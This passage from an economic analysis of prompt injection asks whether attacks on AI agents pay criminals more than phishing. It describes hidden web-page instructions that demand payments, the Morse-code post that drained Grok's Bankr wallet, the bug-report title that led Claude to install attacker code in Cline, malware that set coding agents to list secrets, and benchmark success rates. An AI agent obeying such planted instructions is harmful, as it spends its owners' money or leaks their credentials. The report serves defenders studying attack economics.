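| Promoting a malicious site in search results and AI answers | 8.1% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 6.2% |

A description of Unit 42's chart gives 5.5 per cent for content moderation, but the shares add up to nearly 100 per cent only with the higher figure. Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages it detected, so 6.2 per cent could be a handful of pages or several hundred. It describes four attempts to obtain a payment.

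In April, Forcepoint, another security company, published ten examples in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Two were attempts to get money. Several others look like jokes or self-promotion. One told the assistant to write a poem about corn, and another told it to credit the site's author and mention cows repeatedly. A third was an attempt to get a secret key, but it also mentioned a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking competition, so it may have been part of a puzzle.

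Sewani thinks the shared wording on different sites points to organised tools rather than isolated experiments, but shared wording can also come from people copying a joke. Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination in their collection, where the most common template asked for random numbers. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the Google and Forcepoint reports, notes that neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

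The reports also overlap. Together with a case that the security company Zscaler described in July, they contain six different requests for money.

| What the hidden text asked the agent to do | Amount | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribe to a "pro" plan | Not given | Unit 42 |
| Donate through a site that offers 3D models | Not given | Unit 42 |
| Buy running shoes | $45 | Unit 42, Zscaler |
| Send money through PayPal | $5,000 | Unit 42, Forcepoint |
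| Donate through Stripe, a payment company | Not given | Forcepoint |
| Buy a software licence | $3 | Zscaler |

Zscaler links the shoe site to the group behind the licence, so the six requests seem to come from at most five operators. Some of them may not be criminals. Hiding a request for donations in a free website's code is bad behaviour, but the money could be going to the person who runs the site.

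The amounts vary widely, and a $3 charge is much easier to explain than a $5,000 one. Sewani considers the $5,000 request a serious attack because it specifies the amount, the payment link and each step. But it gives the agent no reason to pay, it is unrelated to any likely task, and a modest spending limit would stop it.

### The $3 licence

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that posed as the documentation for a Python library, a package of ready-made code. The operators filled the page with search terms so that an agent looking for help with the library would find it. They placed text outside the visible part of the page, claiming that an error in the program was due to a missing licence key, which the agent could buy for $3. They repeated this claim in the structured data that websites provide for search engines, which some agents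 may trust more than ordinary text.

The agent could pay by card through Stripe or in cryptocurrency. After a cryptocurrency payment, the page generated a fake licence key. An agent might then report that it had solved the problem, and its owner would have little reason to question a $3 expense. The site offered the same fake licence to human programmers.

Zscaler gave an agent tools for browsing and paying, told it to work independently, and ran it with 26 different models in a closed environment without real money. Four of the models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If visits were spread evenly over the 26 models and every visiting agent behaved like Zscaler's, 1,000 visits would bring in

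1,000 × 4/26 × $3 ≈ $460

If the site cost $200 to set up, the operators would recover that money after 434 visits. They would need about 40,500 visits to match the $18,500 profit of the invented phishing campaign described earlier.

Real visits would be worth much less. Zscaler deliberately gave its agent no spending limit and didn't require a human to approve the payment. Many agents can't make payments, and owners who allow them can set a limit or ask for confirmation. Traffic also isn't spread evenly over models, so the result depends on which ones people connect to their wallets, and the two Llama models are old.

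Many newer models are also harder to fool. Anthropic reported that no attack on its browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios with Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8. Results were far worse in February 2026, when VentureBeat reported that a single attack on an Anthropic model that operated a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts the figure was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. These tests used different attacks and settings, so they don't measure the improvement precisely. But they show that repeated attempts help the attacker, who can practise on a public agent as often as the budget allows.

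The next table shows how much the result changes with the inputs. It assumes, for illustration, that one in 50 visiting agents can pay without asking anyone. The lower rate of obedience comes from Khodayari and colleagues' measurements of closed models, although those models were summarising pages, not shopping.

| Share of models that obey | Agents able to pay | Income from 1,000 visits | Visits needed to recover $200 |
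|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 26 | All | $462 | 434 |
| 4 in 26 | 1 in 50 | $9.23 | 21,667 |
| 5 in 800 | All | $18.75 | 10,667 |
| 5 in 800 | 1 in 50 | $0.38 | 533,334 |

Half a million visits by agents is a lot for a page about a library that doesn't exist, because few agents would search for it unless something else had mentioned it first. The operators seem to have understood this, because they ran ten projects on GitHub that linked to similar sites, including a supposed visa tool and a program for reserving restaurant tables. Reusing one page design for ten subjects spreads the fixed cost and avoids relying on one search term.

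Nobody has shown that the licence ever sold. The cryptocurrency wallet on the page had received payments, but for more than the licence price, and Zscaler suspects that the operators had used it in earlier attacks. Card payments wouldn't appear in the wallet, so some sales may have gone undetected.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a second site that Zscaler tested, which imitated the cryptocurrency service DeBank. Its hidden text told models to rank the fake site first, a criminal form of the paid manipulation of AI answers. Two of the 26 models accepted the site as genuine in some conditions, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real one. An agent that checks a second source is therefore harder to deceive, and the check costs its owner very little.

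Criminals may not need hidden instructions to profit from shopping agents. In November 2026 CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reported that AI assistants were accidentally steering shoppers towards shops that scammers had created with AI. A fake shop can take money from people as well as agents. An agent that buys from one is only doing what its user wanted, so a filter that looks for injected instructions would find nothing on the page. A criminal who already knows how to build fake shops would probably get a better return from them than from hidden instructions.

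### Injection tools for $150 a month

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack. The report is based on research published in July by the email security company Proofpoint, whose analysts had been reading closed criminal forums.

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools that produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. Criminals were developing the tools and advertising them for sale. Proofpoint reproduces samples of what the tools generate but doesn't document a completed sale, a buyer or a victim. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, blurred the difference between advertising and completed sales by writing that criminals were "discussing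 and selling" the tools.

An advertisement is weak evidence that a product works. Rapid7, a security company that studied criminal AI products, found little independent verification of what many of them can do. Proofpoint doubts that one of the samples would work. It is a PDF confidentiality agreement containing an instruction to send all spreadsheets to an outside address, but the instruction is in a part of the file that an agent might never read.

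The calendar tool looks more practical. Some calendars add invitations automatically, before the recipient accepts them. If the recipient then asks an assistant to summarise the day's meetings, the assistant reads the attacker's text without anybody clicking on anything. An ordinary phishing invitation works only if the recipient follows a link. In Proofpoint's example, the attacker instructs the assistant to upload financial data and then delete the instruction.

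These tools help with the easy part of an attack, writing and hiding text, which was already cheap. A buyer who pays $150 a month still has to find victims whose assistants can read private files and send them out. Most of the samples are meant to steal data or passwords rather than money, so the buyer would then have to turn what they stole into cash. The seller's business is safer, because twenty subscribers would bring in $3,000 a month even if none of them stole anything.

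Proofpoint suspects that deceiving people still works so well that criminals haven't switched to attacking AI systems on a large scale. It expects more criminals to try as companies deploy more applications worth attacking. Tools for these attacks would be worth considerably more to a buyer who could reach agents that already hold valuable credentials or control a wallet.

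## Thefts through agents that hold tokens and wallets

Some agents already hold credentials and wallets, and thieves have stolen cryptocurrency worth $100,000 or more from at least two of these agents. In two other incidents, attackers used agents to find or obtain programmers' credentials, but nobody has shown that they made money from it.

| Incident | How the attacker got in | What the agent could do | Loss | Did the attacker deceive a model? |
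|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXBT, March 2025 | The agent's control panel | Send cryptocurrency | About $100,000 | No, according to its maintainer |
| Nx, August 2025 | A flaw in the project's build process | Read files on programmers' computers | Over 2,000 passwords and keys | Only after malware was already running |
| Cline, February 2026 | The title of a bug report | Run commands on a build server | A publishing credential, but no known money | Yes |
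| Grok and Bankr, May 2026 | A post in Morse code | Send cryptocurrency | $155,000–200,000, of which 80 per cent came back | Yes |

### Two emptied wallets

AIXBT is an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets. It also controlled a "simulation wallet", which it used to build model portfolios but held real money. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, somebody got into the agent's control panel at 2 a.m. on 18 March 2025 and queued two instructions. AIXBT then sent the intruder 55.5 ether.

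AIXBT's account posted that it "got baited" into sending the money, while the maintainer blamed unauthorised access to the infrastructure, according to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*. The maintainer had a reason to defend the agent, because AIXBT's own cryptocurrency fell by more than 21 per cent that day, as The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports. But the agent's explanation is unreliable too, since the agent also got the size of the loss wrong. An ordinary break-in is the more likely explanation. If so, better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have helped, because an agent is supposed to follow instructions from its control panel.

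Someone stole cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on X, without having to break into anything. The wallet came from Bankr, a service whose bot makes cryptocurrency payments that people request in ordinary language. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that nobody at xAI, the company that makes Grok, administered this wallet, and that Grok's X account had full control of it. Anyone who could get Grok to post the right sentence could therefore spend the money in the wallet.

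CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft from posts on X, although the attacker's message had been deleted. The attacker first sent Grok's wallet a Bankr membership certificate, which reportedly unlocked more ways to transfer money, and then posted a message in Morse code. Grok translated the message in a public reply that tagged Bankr's bot with a request to send the attacker 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB, and the bot sent them.

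Grok had only translated a message, an ordinary task for a chatbot. The theft succeeded because Bankr's bot treated the translation as a payment order from the wallet's owner. Bankr's developer said that an earlier version of the bot had ignored all replies from Grok to prevent this kind of attack, but that the latest rewrite had left out that rule.

According to the developer, 80 per cent of the money came back, which left the attacker with between $31,000 and $40,000. CryptoSlate reports that the attacker may have kept some of this as an informal reward for finding the flaw. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the recipient reportedly sold the DRB soon after the transfer. Selling so much of a small cryptocurrency usually lowers its price, so the full amount may have sold for less than its quoted value.

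Even $31,000 is more than the $18,500 profit of the hypothetical phishing campaign described earlier, and the attack required little more than a membership certificate and a few posts. But it is harder to repeat on new victims than a phishing campaign, because few agents both control a six-figure sum and take requests from strangers. Bankr also blocked the method afterwards.

No confirmed theft from a shopping agent seems to have become public in 2026, although security companies found web pages containing instructions for agents to make payments. Thieves who want cryptocurrency can also steal it directly from people, as they did with the fake trading agent that Pogorelec described.

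### Passwords from programmers' computers

Nx is a set of tools for building software that programmers download from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. In August 2025 an attacker obtained the project's publishing token, a secret string that lets its holder release new versions.

The attacker stole the publishing token through a flaw in the project's build process, without having to fool a model. A change on 21 August introduced the flaw, which let outsiders run their own code. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI coding agents for malware in the Nx malicious package* suggests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, probably wrote the change. The maintainers quickly removed the flaw from the main version of the code, but *Malicious Nx packages used in two waves of supply chain attack* explains that the attacker used an outdated version that still contained it. On 24 August the attacker altered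 the build process so that it sent the token to an outside server.

Two days later the attacker released infected versions of Nx, containing malware that ran as soon as somebody installed the package. It searched for passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet files, according to TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak*. It also looked for coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and instructed any it found to list sensitive files.

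The agents could already read those files, so a thief didn't have to give them new permissions. The malware was running on the same computer and could have searched the files itself, but using an agent saves the thief from writing a thorough search program. An agent's activity may also look less suspicious than that of an unfamiliar program. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* compares the method to "living off the land", in which intruders use trusted programs they find on a victim's computer.

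The malware then uploaded what it found to more than 1,400 public pages on GitHub, in a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. Using GitHub meant the attacker didn't have to run a server to receive the files, but it also let other criminals take them. A stolen key is worth less to each thief when many have it, as with the bank passwords based on dogs' names.

Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises* reports that researchers confirmed the leak of more than 2,000 different secrets. In a second phase, the attackers used stolen GitHub credentials to make thousands of private repositories public. This badly harmed the victims, but publishing a company's code doesn't in itself earn money, and how much the attackers earned is unknown. The TeamPCP group, by contrast, had a plan for making money, because it worked with gangs that already specialised in extortion.

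### A bug report with instructions for Claude

In the Cline case, the attacker did have to deceive a model. Cline makes a coding agent, and in December 2025 it set up Claude to sort its bug reports on GitHub. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and that Claude could run commands on a server while reading one.

Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed what happened next from public records with help from an AI tool. In late January 2026, somebody submitted a report whose title began with "Performance Issue", followed by an instruction for Claude to install a supposed helper program before continuing. When Claude installed it, the program ran the attacker's code.

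Claude's job had limited permissions and no access to the publishing token, but it shared a cache, a temporary store of files, with another job that released new versions of Cline every night. An attacker could fill the cache until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then put malicious ones in their place. The nightly job would load them and run the attacker's code with access to the token. After deceiving Claude, an attacker therefore still needed to know how GitHub builds software.

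The attacker could copy much of this work from Adnan Khan, a security researcher who had reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January and tested it on a public copy of the project. Bargury found that the attacker had reused the wording of Khan's tests, which made the fixed cost far lower than you would expect from the attack's complexity.

Cline didn't act on Khan's report until he published it on 9 February. It then removed Claude's bug-sorting job within 30 minutes, but deleted the wrong publishing token. On 17 February somebody used the exposed token to release an unauthorised version of Cline. This version installed OpenClaw, the agent described earlier, without asking the user. Apart from the instruction to install OpenClaw, the release was identical to the previous one, according to OSV's security advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7*.

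This version had about 4,000 downloads in eight hours, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The number of computers affected was probably lower than the 4,000 in the headline, because automated systems download packages too. Cline found no evidence that anyone's data had been exposed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*.

Bargury thinks the evidence fits a security researcher's unauthorised demonstration better than a crime for profit. OpenClaw is a genuine program, and the same GitHub account had tested a different weakness in another company's practice project the day before. The person behind the account remains unknown.

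A thief could have used the same access to distribute malware. If each of the 4,000 downloads had infected a computer, and the thief had sold access to each victim's accounts for $5, the old Genesis Market median, the sales would have brought in $20,000, slightly more than the phishing campaign's profit. Programmers' computers often hold keys to company systems, so a specialised buyer might have paid much more.

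In July, researchers found other ways to control agents but didn't steal anything. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Manifold Security made Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read a user's email, documents and calendar. Another browser extension could start one of the assistant's built-in tasks by faking a mouse click with six lines of code, because the assistant's software didn't check whether the click was real. A thief would have to get the victim to install a malicious extension and then find something in the victim's email that could be turned into money.

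### False news for trading agents

Agents that trade shares control larger sums than most shopping agents do. In 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested whether someone who can only post messages online could control such an agent's trades.

Their main test agent used GPT-4o-mini, an older, inexpensive OpenAI model. It received prices, technical indicators and news about a company, then decided whether to buy, sell or hold its shares. The researchers added a false item to the news and checked whether the decision changed. They repeated this with many different false items for 15 American companies.

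| Text added to the news | Share of decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent, such as to ignore its rules | 14% |
| False information of all kinds | 62% |
| False reports of specific events | 79% |
| The two most effective false reports | 100% |

The agent usually ignored instructions that conflicted with its task. But a trading agent is supposed to react to news, and a report that a chief executive has been arrested is a good reason to sell. A filter for prompt injection would miss a fake report of this kind, just as it would miss a fake shop.

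The wording mattered more than the claim. Removing the source or the word "BREAKING" from the report of the arrest cut its success rate from 100 per cent to zero. An attacker also has to write a separate post for each company, because posts about one company changed decisions about another only 7 per cent of the time.

Choosing a newer model didn't reliably help. In a smaller set of tests, GPT-5 changed its decision 45 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. But when the researchers mixed unlabelled false items into the news, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two newer models, changed 70 and 72 per cent of their decisions, against 60 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 46 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers used the items that had worked best on the main agent, so the rates would be lower for a typical attack. The attacks' success rate fell to 9 per cent when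 three analyst agents reported to a fourth, which summarised their views for a trader.

The attack didn't weaken when the researchers added as many as 240 ordinary headlines, but they didn't test what happens when genuine reports contradict the false one. A large company would probably deny its chief executive's arrest within minutes, and an agent that waited for confirmation would not act on the false report.

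### Why $16,000 of orders earns about $10

Wang and Saxena also simulated repeated attacks over two months of real share prices. Each agent had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. Each false item that encouraged buying led an agent to place orders worth $16,000 to $17,000. Writing an item with AI cost less than a cent, yet the researchers estimate that an attacker would make only about $10 per agent.

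The attacker can't get most of the $16,000, because the agent pays it to whoever sells the shares. The agent's owner gets shares worth roughly what they cost, and may even profit. In the simulation, agents that were repeatedly encouraged to buy finished with an average of $1,309 more than they otherwise would have, mainly because one of the six stocks rose sharply. Agents that repeatedly received bad news finished with $309 less, and neither amount went to the attacker.

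To make money, the attacker has to buy shares before posting the false news, then sell them after the agents have pushed up the price. In a simple model, orders worth Q dollars raise the price by a fraction λQ, where λ measures how sensitive the price is to trading. An attacker who buys X dollars of shares beforehand earns

profit = λ × X × Q − trading costs

The effects of the attacker's own purchase and sale on the price cancel out in this model.

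Wang and Saxena use a λ of about 10⁻⁷ for a rarely traded stock. If λ is the fractional change in price per dollar of orders, then $16,000 of orders raises the price by 0.16 per cent. On average the agent pays about half of that increase, or about $13 in total, which is within their range of $5 to $20. The price of a large company's shares would move less.

Suppose the attacker buys $10,000 of shares and pays 0.2 per cent, or $20, in trading costs.

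| Agents that buy | Total orders | Rise in price | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16,000 | 0.16% | −$4 |
| 10 | $160,000 | 1.6% | $140 |
| 100 | $1.6 million | 16% | $1,580 |

At the researchers' estimate of $10 per agent, an attacker would need 1,850 agents to match the phishing campaign's $18,500. In the simple model, an attacker with $100,000 of shares would need only 117 agents, but they would all have to buy the same rarely traded stock at about the same time. The model is also less reliable for such large price changes, because other shareholders would start selling. Wang and Saxena don't estimate how many agents read the same news, so the size of the opportunity is unknown.

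The $10 estimate leaves out further obstacles. The attacker needs capital, a fast connection to the market and a brokerage account, which is usually in a real person's name. Regulators already treat this kind of deception as market manipulation, and can look for people who bought shares just before the false report appeared. L in the profit formula is therefore much higher than for an anonymous phisher. The method would best suit somebody who already owned a rarely traded stock and wanted to sell it at a higher price.

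In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. American shares lost about $136 billion in value within three minutes. The fall itself didn't transfer any money to the hackers, who could have profited only by betting on it beforehand.

### Customers who talk agents into refunds

By contrast, a customer who persuades a company's service agent to grant an undeserved refund gains a small sum but keeps nearly all of it, without having to find a buyer or trade against anyone.

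Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested how often this might work, using 100 messages from customers seeking benefits they aren't entitled to, across ten kinds of service. Five models played the company's agent. Separate runs of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored each reply from 0 to 5 for how far it gave in to the customer, and Zhang counted a 4 or 5 as a success.

| Service | Successful attempts |
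|---|---|
| Airline support | About 56% |
| Hotel front desk | About 28% |
| Bank, car dealer and shopping hotline | 13–17% |
| Housing, healthcare and second-hand marketplace | 2–6% |

The customers' success rate also varied by model. After adjustment for the kind of service and the scorer, it was 26.5 per cent against DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5 per cent against GPT-5 and 6.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.1. The most effective technique, splitting a request into harmless-looking parts and asking the agent to combine them, worked 26 per cent of the time. Telling the agent to ignore its instructions worked 10 per cent of the time.

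These results show which agents are easiest to persuade, but not how much money a customer could make. The agents had no tools, so they couldn't issue a refund, and Zhang scored only the first reply. A real customer could keep arguing, but the company might require a human to approve the payment. The airline result is based on an average of only ten messages per service. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also scored their own replies, though the two scorers ranked the techniques in the same order.

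As an invented example of what the method might earn, suppose a customer asks an airline's agent for a $300 refund, the agent agrees 56 per cent of the time, and the airline pays one in ten of the refunds its agent promises. Each attempt would be worth about $17 on average. That could be worthwhile for a passenger who already has a ticket and can spare ten minutes. A criminal would need about 1,100 attempts, each with a separate booking, to earn as much as the phishing campaign, before subtracting the cost of the tickets.

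Companies also know who their customers are. An airline can cancel a ticket, reverse a credit or close an account when it discovers the deception, and a series of similar requests would be easy to find in its records. This limits professional fraud more than occasional cheating, since a passenger who asks for one undeserved refund may look like any other dissatisfied customer.

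## Which changes would make attacks on models pay

Agents that can spend their owners' money reached a mass market in autumn 2026. Meta released one, called Muse, in the United States and Canada on 8 September. More than 10 million people there set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI introduced a rival called Dots the same month. These agents give criminals something new to steal, but attacking them pays only if it earns more than ordinary fraud, which AI is making cheaper.

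### What the new agents can spend

OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through any accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that on 2 December OpenAI launched Dots in Europe and opened it to customers who pay $20 a month, after testing it with those who pay $100.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts that people mostly use Muse to shop and that their average purchase is over $200. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that demand was so high in the first week that Meta had to get Stripe to raise credit limits. If an agent regularly spends $200, a fraudulent charge of that size may not stand out, so v could be much higher than the $3 of the fake software licence.

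It is less clear how much of the money a thief could keep. Сизов (2026) reports in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* that Muse buys through a connector from Plaid, a company that links payment apps to bank accounts. A thief would need an account to receive the payment, and the bank might reverse it. Both six-figure thefts from agents avoided these problems because they involved cryptocurrency.

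### A campaign aimed at agents

Suppose a criminal sends 100,000 emails with a hidden instruction to pay $200. One recipient in 100 has an agent that reads the email and can pay without asking, and 1 per cent of these agents obey. The criminal keeps half of the money after refunds and fees. Each email costs a cent, as in the phishing example, and preparing the attack costs $2,000. With L set to zero,

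profit = 100,000 × (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5 × $200 − $0.01) − $2,000 = −$2,000

Ten agents obey, and the criminal's share of their payments just covers the cost of the emails.

These figures are invented, and one recipient in 100 is probably too high. The United States and Canada have about 380 million people. About one in 150 of them uses Muse daily, which is a quarter of its users, and not all of those daily users will let it pay without asking them first.

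The next table changes one number at a time.

| What changes | From | To | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | −$2,000 |
| Recipients whose agent can pay without asking | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | $7,000 |
| Agents that obey | 1% | 3.1% | $100 |
| Agents that obey | 1% | 0.1% | −$2,900 |
| Amount each agent pays | $200 | $20 | −$2,900 |
| Share of the money the criminal keeps | 50% | 5% | −$2,900 |
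| Share of the money the criminal keeps | 50% | 100% | −$1,000 |
| Cost of each email | 1 cent | 0.1 cent | −$1,100 |
| Cost of preparing the attack | $2,000 | $200 | −$200 |
| Emails sent | 100,000 | 1 million | −$2,000 |

Sending more emails doesn't help, because each one earns only what it costs. Cheaper preparation can save at most $2,000. The number of agents that pay without asking makes the biggest difference, but even the $7,000 is well below the $18,500 that ordinary phishing earns from the same number of emails.

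A phisher could do both by hiding the instruction in phishing emails they were already sending. The emails would cost nothing extra, and the ten agents that followed the instruction would bring in $1,000. But filters may treat hidden text as a warning sign. The phishing campaign takes in $20,000, so if the hidden text caused filters to block one in twenty of the emails that would have succeeded, the phisher would lose $1,000, as much as the agents brought in.

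### How often agents obey

The best public measurements come from competitions in which people try to inject instructions into leading agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes, describe one such competition. Gray Swan, the security firm that runs the competitions, selected 1,804 of the attacks for a benchmark with 37 tasks. The attacks include attempts to steal private data and obtain payments.

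The results below come from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) and Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). They show the chance that at least one attack succeeds within the given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | September |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | September |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | September |
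| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% | September |
| Meta's Muse Spark | – | 16.5% | July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | July |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4% | July |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% | July |

Most of the other companies' models in the September test had rates between 24 and 53 per cent after 15 attempts. The July and September results aren't directly comparable, because Gray Swan added attacks and tasks in between. Opus 5, for example, had scored only 2.0 per cent in July. Anthropic chose to publish these figures, but Gray Swan ran the tests, and it tested the Claude models without Anthropic's special protections against injection.

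If every attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1 per cent chance of success, 15 attempts would succeed at least once 38 per cent of the time. The measured rate was 20 per cent, which suggests that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. An attacker may therefore gain more by finding an easier task than by repeating attempts on the same one.

Terra and Luna, the less capable versions of GPT-5.6, were also easier to attack than Sol. This could matter for Dots, because Forlini reports that OpenAI now sends some of its tasks to models that use less computing power than its best one. Dots runs on newer models than those in the July test, but if the pattern still holds, saving money on computing will raise q.

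Developers are hard to compare in more detail. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in June 2026 and found that they disclosed different things about prompt injection.

### Attacks that AI systems write

A criminal can automate the writing of the hidden instruction. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes three automated methods that the company uses to attack its own models. In the test, a user mentions private details, such as a passport number, and then asks the assistant to summarise an email. The email contains an instruction to send those details to the attacker.

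In one method, a second language model keeps rewriting the email until the attack works. Another starts with a plain request, adds random tokens and keeps those that make the assistant more likely to comply. Both need the probability that the attack will succeed, which an outsider usually can't see. The third method needs only the assistant's replies, so a criminal could use something similar against a public agent.

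Gray Swan has built a stronger automated attacker, Shade, which uses search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Its results against Opus 5 in coding tasks show how much the success rate depends on the attacker.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Successful attempts | With injection detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Shade, July | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Shade, September | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Stronger version of Shade, September | 90.93% | 18.21% |

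The September tests, unlike July's, included a safeguard that passes some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and this probably explains part of the first increase. Gray Swan trained the stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. In February, VentureBeat had reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but resisting every attempt by one attacker is evidently weak evidence that a model will resist another.

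Real criminals would do worse than the stronger Shade. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 tasks used in the test and gave it 200 attempts at each. A criminal doesn't know what the victim's agent will be doing, and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection.

Fable 5.1 did better, but the stronger attacker still succeeded in 56.87 per cent of attempts without detectors and 12.80 per cent with them. All the successes without detectors came from requests that a safeguard against hacking had passed to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so the safeguard had made the product more vulnerable to this kind of attack.

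Testing an injection is also cheap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) listed prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens in June. By November the newer Fable 5.2 cost $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At 20,000 input and 2,000 output tokens per attempt, 200 attempts would have cost $60 in June and $48 in November. Training a program like Shade costs more, but a developer could sell it to many criminals. F was already low for injection, so automation helps attackers mainly by raising q.

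### One model behind many inboxes

In Florêncio and Herley's model, careful internet users protect careless ones, but shared agents weaken that protection. If a million people have the same agent read their email, their own care in reading it matters much less. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim.

An attacker can practise on Dots with a $20 subscription, but the attack won't transfer perfectly to other users' agents, because they have different instructions, accounts and conversations. For this reason, Google requires its test injections to work across many conversations, which makes them harder to write.

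A shared agent also lets the developer protect every user at once. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains that Google can block a new attack by changing a central set of rules, which is faster than retraining a model. If one recipient in ten had an agent that could pay without asking, the campaign in the table would earn $7,000. But if the developer blocked the email after the first 10,000 copies, the criminal would lose $1,100.

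### Ordinary crime gets cheaper too

Cheaper AI also makes the alternatives to attacking a model more profitable for criminals. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) value an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing it. They argue that criminals used to choose between a tailored attack on a few people and a crude attack on many because tailoring took human work, which language models can now do for every victim.

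The tests used models available in early 2025, and several used half a million emails from Enron, a bankrupt American energy company.

| Task | Cost of the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find passwords in the Enron emails | $60–100 | Over 600, against about 300 for older software that cost $1.50 |
| Find blackmail material in the same emails | Several thousand dollars | An employee's affair with a colleague |
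| Find flaws in 200 little-used browser extensions | $270 | 19 real flaws, three of them serious |
| Send $500 from a bank account that is already logged in | $3 | Worked, with the researchers carrying out the model's instructions |

Carlini and colleagues considered some of these attacks too expensive to use widely in 2025, but expected prices to fall. The $270 also doesn't include checking 54 reported flaws by hand. In the bank test, a thief would have failed because the real bank asks for a second confirmation before paying a new recipient.

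These methods raise the profit an attack on a model has to beat. The invented phishing campaign finds 100 victims worth $200 each and makes a profit of $18,500. If the criminals spend another $3 per victim on a model that helps them take 10 per cent more from each, their profit rises to $20,200.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) add in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that attackers can afford to fail often if each attempt is cheap. This also applies to prompt injection, but they focus mainly on conventional software that was once too obscure to be worth attacking.

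Better software defences could push criminals towards attacking models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, uses AI to help defenders secure critical software. But small programs get much less attention. When Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws they had found in browser extensions, only one developer replied. Criminals shut out of well-protected software can therefore turn to neglected software or phishing before they need to attack a model.

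Criminals would be more likely to switch from phishing to injection attacks if phishing became less effective. If better login security cut the phishing campaign's success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, its profit would fall to $2,500. The injection campaign would then be the better choice if one recipient in ten had an agent that could pay without asking for approval.

### Limits, approval and refunds

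Companies can make injection unprofitable without stopping every attack. A limit on what an agent may spend reduces v. If one recipient in ten had a suitable agent, a $20 limit would turn the criminal's $7,000 profit into a $2,000 loss. Refunds would have the same effect if they cut the criminal's share of the money from 50 to 5 per cent. A separate account with a small balance would also limit how much a criminal could steal, as long as the agent could not reach the owner's other accounts.

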